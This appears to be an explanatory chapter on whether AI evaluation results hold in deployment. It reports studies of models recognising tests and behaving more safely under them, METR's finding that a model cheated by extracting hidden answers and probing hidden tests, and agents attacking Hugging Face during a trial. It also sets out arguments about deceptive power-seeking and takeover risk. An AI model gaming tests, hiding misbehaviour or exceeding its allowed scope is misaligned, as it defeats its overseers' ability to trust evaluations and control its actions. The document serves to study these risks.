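The people's choices matter because GPT-4's descriptions might simply have been better. However, only 13 research assistants took part, and when the older GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, models and people chose the model-written film summaries about equally often. In answer to critics, *Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) notes that the human texts included real shop listings and abstracts, which experts typically write. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may have a weaker or stronger preference for model-written text. If the preference persists, sellers and job applicants will have a reason to let a model write for them, which is another case of strategic classification.

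### Measuring the model's own effect

The most reliable check is a comparison group that the model doesn't affect. The bookshop could choose some novels at random and ignore their forecasts when arranging the tables. If similar novels sell 20 copies with the forecasts in use and 10 without, the difference measures how much of the sales the forecasts cause. In this case each copy forecast adds about half a copy in sales, so the forecasts should settle as the shop refits the model. A police force could send a small share of patrols to random areas, and a lender could approve a few applicants its model would reject. Such tests cost money and sometimes do other harm, so the comparison group should be no larger than the measurement requires.

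Comparing randomly selected individuals misses effects that spread between people. If writers learn that angry posts get more attention, users with a chronological feed will see angrier posts too. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their baseline. Developers can instead compare whole towns or markets where these can be kept separate.

Developers should also log which records the model helped produce. For every case, they need the model's output, the action someone took and the probability of that action at the time. The police correction depends on knowing how likely a patrol was to visit each area, and it can't work for an area that patrols never visit. For language models, the log should include the source and date of each text, and whether a model wrote it.

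For systems that learn from behaviour, the third check is to ask a random sample of users what they wanted and compare their answers with what they did. The comparison needs to cover small groups separately, since an average can hide serious harm to a few people. Users' answers are still a proxy, though. Users in the Twitter study favoured removing hostility towards their own side and keeping the rest, and a gullible user might say they were glad of the chatbot's encouragement.

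Larger models mostly strengthen a feedback mechanism that already exists in simple ones. A two-colour urn model can produce a runaway feedback loop, and a fitted bell curve can collapse when it is refitted to its own output. When Williams and colleagues repeated their experiment with models of up to 27 billion parameters, the harmful behaviour appeared again. Language models can also adjust much more finely to the person they are talking to, which makes harmful behaviour harder to find. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 20 with the susceptible 2% of users.

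## Judging whether test results can be trusted

A good test result is useful only if the model behaves in use as it did in the test. To check this, a reviewer lists the conditions that must hold for the result to carry over, then looks for evidence on each. The list is short for a regression. For a language model, one condition is that the model treats tests and real work alike, which testers of regressions hardly ever had to consider.

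### Why a held-out test works for a regression

Suppose the warehouse uses its packing formula to predict whether each order will be ready by noon. To find out how often the prediction is wrong, the supervisor stops adjusting the formula, picks 185 new orders at random from the kind the formula will be used on, and counts the errors. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, guarantees with 95% confidence that the error rate in the sample is within 10 percentage points of the true rate. The number of parameters doesn't matter, so 185 cases would also be enough for a trillion-parameter model under the same conditions.

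Test results can be trusted if the formula stays the same after the test and the test orders are drawn at random from the orders it will process in use. The supervisor can arrange both. The formula always gives the same output for the same inputs, and nothing in the inputs marks an order as part of a test.

A regression's test results can still mislead if a clerk tidied the test data by hand and the live data are messier. But the reviewer can check for this by listing the regression's inputs and comparing their values in the two datasets.

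### How many requirements to test

A single error rate measures little of what people want from a language model. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cover more by using many specific requirements. They prove how many new requirements an evaluator must test to find out whether success on the training requirements carries over to others.

The score for each requirement is the square of the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the pass mark. If a shop's chatbot may quote a wrong price in 5% of replies and does so in 25%, the excess is 0.20 and the score is 0.04. A chatbot that does better than the pass mark on a requirement scores 0, so doing extra well on one requirement can't make up for failing another. The quantity being estimated is the average score over all the requirements that represent the intention, minus the average score over the training requirements.

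For an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, their simplest method needs N new requirements and k examples of each, both rounded up:

N = 8 × log(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε

With an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is 3,506 and k is 10. The evaluator also makes 3,506 random draws from the training requirements, each with ten fresh examples, for a total of 70,120 examples.

An error of 0.1 is larger than it sounds because the scores are squares. A model that met every training requirement but missed every new one by 30 percentage points would have a gap of only 0.09, so an estimate of zero would still be within the permitted error. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 new requirements with 100 examples each. A more elaborate method that tests most requirements on few examples and a few requirements on many needs far fewer examples in total when the permitted error is small. But Shalev-Shwartz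 and Shashua prove that, in the worst case, the number of requirements every method needs grows with 1/ε².

The pass-or-fail version is more practical for most reviewers. The evaluator draws 60 requirements, tests each on 35 examples and accepts the model only if it passes all 60. A model that misses more than 10% of requirements by more than 10 percentage points has at most a 5% chance of being accepted. However, a model exactly on a pass mark may fail through bad luck.

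Somebody still has to write the requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate them, but warn that the agent may share blind spots with the model under test, and that many near-duplicate requirements can still leave out important parts of the intention.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's guarantee also concerns averages and does not cover individual cases. It is therefore compatible with proofs that no finite set of observations can generally certify a system over an unlimited range of inputs. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites these proofs and notes that rare failures add up at large scale. Suppose a dangerous answer never appeared in 70,120 randomly chosen examples. With 95% confidence, its rate is below about 1 in 23,000, which would still allow about 40 dangerous answers a day from a model that handles a million requests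 a day.

### The assumption that fails

The theorem assumes that the model is finished before the evaluation, that the evaluator draws the requirements independently from the population that represents the intention, and that the examples are fresh draws from each requirement's own data. Losses and pass marks must lie between 0 and 1. If the developers use the results to change the model or choose between versions, they need a new sample.

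A model that behaves differently under test can still satisfy the first of these conditions, because its parameters may not change. The assumption about the examples fails, because the requirement is about ordinary conversations and the evaluator has sampled conversations that look like tests.

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 30% of ordinary conversations but in only 2% of those it recognises as tests, and it recognises 90% of tests. The measured rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%, so the model meets a requirement that the rate be at most 5%. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be far below the 30% rate in ordinary conversations.

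### Which models recognise tests

A model's recognition that it is being tested can grow without anyone training for it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a training run that was part of making OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. During the run, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was taking such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero. These figures miss any recognition that the model did not write in its reasoning.

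If evaluation awareness rose predictably with model size, reviewers could trust tests of models below some threshold. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a rise across 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity on prompts that resembled tests and on prompts that resembled ordinary use, then took the difference between the two averages as a direction. They measured how well a new prompt's position along that direction distinguished the two kinds of prompt. The distinction became clearer in larger models, following a power law.

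The researchers left out the Qwen models, which did not fit, because they suspected that those models had seen test questions in training. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included them, tested more sizes per family and found no such law. The table shows some of the results. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how often the model was right when Manek asked it directly whether a prompt was a test.

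| Model | Parameters (billions) | AUC from internal activity | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.59 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 0.87 | 51% |

One of the smallest models had the clearest internal signal, but when asked, it did no better than guessing and gave a usable answer only 60% of the time. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the test questions and found none, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen.

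The largest of these studies, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), falls in between. It asked 37 open models to sort conversations into tests and ordinary use. A tenfold increase in size raised the AUC by only about 0.07, while training a model to follow instructions raised it by 0.05 to 0.17. The best model reached 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people.

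Much of that skill depended on layout. Nayan and colleagues used a set of prompts in which some ordinary requests were formatted like a benchmark and some tests looked like casual chat. The score of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fell from 0.68 to 0.51 because it classified nearly everything in benchmark format as a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports that smaller models rely on format, while larger ones often reason about the context. The largest model in that study has about 14 billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about today's commercial systems. If the pattern continues, reformatting tests will no longer help disguise them.

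A model's size seems to be a poor guide to whether it can recognise a test, so a reviewer has to measure that ability in each model.

### Measuring what recognition does

A model may recognise a test and still behave as usual, so the reviewer also needs to measure whether recognition changes its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues did this by giving 35 models the same harmful requests with different introductions and using another language model to judge whether each answer complied.

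| Introduction | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

Telling the models about a grader lowered their rate of unsafe behavior by about five percentage points on average, and one of the two introductions in the table lowered one model's rate by 44 points. But telling them that the situation was real had a similar effect, and calling it hypothetical raised one model's rate by 30 points. The wording of a scenario can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Most models didn't react much, since only 21 of the 140 comparisons were statistically significant.

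A reviewer can easily copy the method by writing pairs of requests that differ only in how much they resemble a test and comparing the results. Nayan and colleagues also ran identical harmless requests twice and found almost no difference, so the effects on harmful requests were not noise from the test software. A small gap is reassuring only about the cue that the reviewer varied. Singh and Chaudhary also tried removing test cues from prompts while suppressing the matching internal activity. Together, these steps changed the models' behaviour on about 71% of 200 prompts that had triggered strong recognition of a test, a higher share than either step achieved alone.

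Großmann cites work suggesting that evaluation awareness can make a model look safer in tests than it is. The most direct way to check a deployed model's test results is to compare them with a random sample of its real work, which requires access to the logs.

### Three readings of one test

A test result can depend on what counts as success, even when everybody agrees on what the model did. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long a skilled person would need.

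GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

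| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator drops the tasks it cheated on. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so it is below 20 hours if cheating counts as failure and above 20 hours otherwise. Dropping tasks also leaves less data. In METR's case, it removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the interval was so wide.

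The 11.3-hour figure suits an employer who can't accept a hacked result, though it probably understates what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of the hacked tasks honestly. The figure that counts cheating as success partly measures skill at breaking METR's tests, which matters to someone worried about security. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI supplied to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals, so this outside judgment depended partly on the company's own results.

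The model's cheating and attempts to hide misbehaviour were fairly overt, which METR found reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model showed much less of this behaviour, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. With a regression, a lower error rate on a fair sample is always good news. With a model like this, a cleaner result could mean either that it behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour better. METR says that no ordinary test before release can show which, because that takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

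OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it tells readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

### When it makes sense to speak of goals

METR could count how often the model cheated without deciding what its goal was. Predicting what the model will do next is harder, and people often try to predict it by assuming the model has a goal, such as getting the scorer to record a success.

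The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he described it as treating something as a rational agent, working out what beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicting that it will act on them. It works even on a thermostat, which can be said to turn on the heating because it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is colder. But anyone who knows how the switch works can predict the same thing without mentioning wants. Hardly anyone can follow a chess computer's calculations, so assuming that it wants to win becomes the best available way to predict its moves. Dennett saw no point between the thermostat and more complicated systems at which real beliefs suddenly begin.

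Many philosophers object that this account explains when it is useful to talk about a system's goals but leaves open whether the system has any. A reviewer can set that question aside, because they need the goal only to predict how the system will behave in cases they have not tested.

Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned the idea into a number in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They compare two predictions of a system's choices. One assumes that the system favours options that serve a stated goal, with the strength of that preference chosen to best fit its behaviour. The other gives every option the same probability. The score is the average difference between the log probabilities that the two predictions gave to the system's actual choices.

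A thermostat that turns a heater on or off to keep a room at 20 degrees gets a goal-directedness score of log 2, or 0.69, if the heater is always in the right state. The score falls to 0.13 if the heater is in the right state 75% of the time, and to 0 if it switches at random. An agent that reliably picks the one useful action out of 1,000 scores 6.9, so the thermostat counts as only slightly goal-directed.

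The result depends on which goals the reviewer considers. A heater that is stuck on scores 0.69 for the goal of being on. The packing formula would also score well if its predictions counted as choices and accuracy as the goal. A reviewer can therefore conclude little from a high score for one goal before comparing it with the scores for others.

A coding agent's goal might be to solve the task as the user intended, or just to get the tests to pass. We can distinguish these goals only with tasks where the agent can pass the tests without doing what the user intended, much as moving the coin distinguished the game agent's possible goals. Even then, the result may hold only for one set of instructions. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, and a goal that changes with the wording is a poor basis for predicting other behavior.

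### The case for a different kind of problem

Some researchers think that capable systems pose a problem that smaller models do not have at all. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann argue that a highly capable model trained with today's methods could learn to exploit its raters' mistakes while taking into account what the raters would notice. It could also form internal representations of goals that apply far beyond its training tasks. Because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, the model could seek power, and behave well in the meantime to avoid being retrained.

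If that is right, a test that covers the right cases will catch a badly fitted regression but could miss a model with the wrong goal, because that model would have a reason to pass.

The argument dates from before ChatGPT, and the evidence has grown more for some parts of it than for others. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat frequently and reason substantially about the test environment, but it did not report systematic power-seeking. There is still little evidence that any current model holds a broad goal across months and settings.

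Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three reasons. More capable systems may be more likely to deceive their developers strategically, especially if much of their reasoning is hidden. People will also give them more work and more freedom, and the systems will be better at causing harm or escaping control if they try.

The essay gives rough guesses of this risk for a company that takes no special precautions. An AI that makes AI research three times as fast would carry a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to 5% for an AI that makes research ten times as fast, and to 25% for one just able to automate it completely. The author calls the numbers very uncertain, and nobody has a way to check them.

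Only the first part concerns a new kind of failure, since the other two apply to any model. A parole score becomes more dangerous when a court stops reviewing it, and a faulty forecast does more damage when it controls more money. Someone could accept most of Redwood's concern about rising risk and still think the difference is one of degree.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers who had objected to predictive decisions about people, reject the idea that AI is a sharp break from earlier technologies. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares it with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to spread through the economy. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people let it do. Organisations can limit that power with restricted permissions, monitoring and automatic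 shut-offs, whether or not the system is aligned.

They also doubt that a powerful system would take an instruction to a catastrophic extreme. They argue that a system would have to prove itself on less important tasks long before anyone trusted it with important work, and that a system that misread instructions so badly would fail those earlier tasks. They treat deception as a serious engineering problem that developers can work on both during development and while the system is in use.

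The proving period is the weak point. It filters out systems that fail openly when little is at stake, but a model that detects low-stakes trials could pass them and behave differently later. It also depends on trials being harmless, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one. Großmann quotes one of these agents from METR's investigation. The agent had described the attack as "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same.

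The rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger. Restricted permissions protect against a model that behaves well only in tests, as long as the model can't bypass them, and they are useful for a regression model too. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly describe the Hugging Face attack as a failure of ordinary containment. The other side can reply that engineers don't usually have to contain a tool that looks for ways out of its own test.

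### Consistent errors and erratic ones

The fear of a model with the wrong goal assumes that its failures will pull in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking models the same questions many times. They split each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by error.

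| Four answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 100% |

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems and questions about AI safety. The multiple-choice analysis used a version of the split that works with probabilities.

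On every task, errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared longer-than-median attempts at each question with shorter ones. The longer attempts were clearly less consistent, though about as accurate.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as inconsistent as those of smaller models or more so, though that trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew, which suggests that greater size did more to help them identify the minimum than to reach it reliably.

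A larger reasoning budget improved accuracy and made errors slightly more consistent in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts worked better. If the model in the second row of the table averaged four independent answers, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its error-incoherence from 50% to 20%. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

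Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. In their example, an AI meant to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted by French poetry and lets the plant melt down. They would therefore put relatively more effort into preventing reward hacking and badly chosen objectives, because an AI that pursues a poor goal it was trained on is still dangerous.

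### What erratic errors leave open

The tasks in the study had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the training objectives for them were not seriously wrong. The study therefore leaves out the case that most worries Ngo and his co-authors, in which training rewards the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that with a poor objective, the bias it causes could come to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since trained much more capable ones for long tasks.

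Scattered answers don't rule out a steady goal. A chess player who loses to a stronger opponent may try a different plan every game while wanting to win all of them. Hägele and colleagues measure whether outcomes repeat, which is easier to define than whether a goal persists. On their measure, a regression is perfectly coherent because it gives the same answer every time and all of its error is bias, but that doesn't make it dangerous.

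The measure can also miss a rule that depends on the situation. One example is the model that gives dangerous advice in 2% of recognised tests and 30% of ordinary conversations. If each attempt is scored 1 for dangerous advice and 0 otherwise, error-incoherence is 98% in the tests (bias² is 0.0004 and variance is 0.0196) and 70% in ordinary conversations. Both figures suggest erratic failure, even though the model consistently follows the simple rule of being more careful in tests.

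A reviewer can run every failed case about 30 times as it stands and another 30 times with the signs of a test removed. Failures that repeat in both sets point to a wrong target or a wrong learned rule. If the failures are scattered in both sets, repeated attempts and independent checks should help. If the two sets differ consistently, the original test result does not describe how the model behaves in use.
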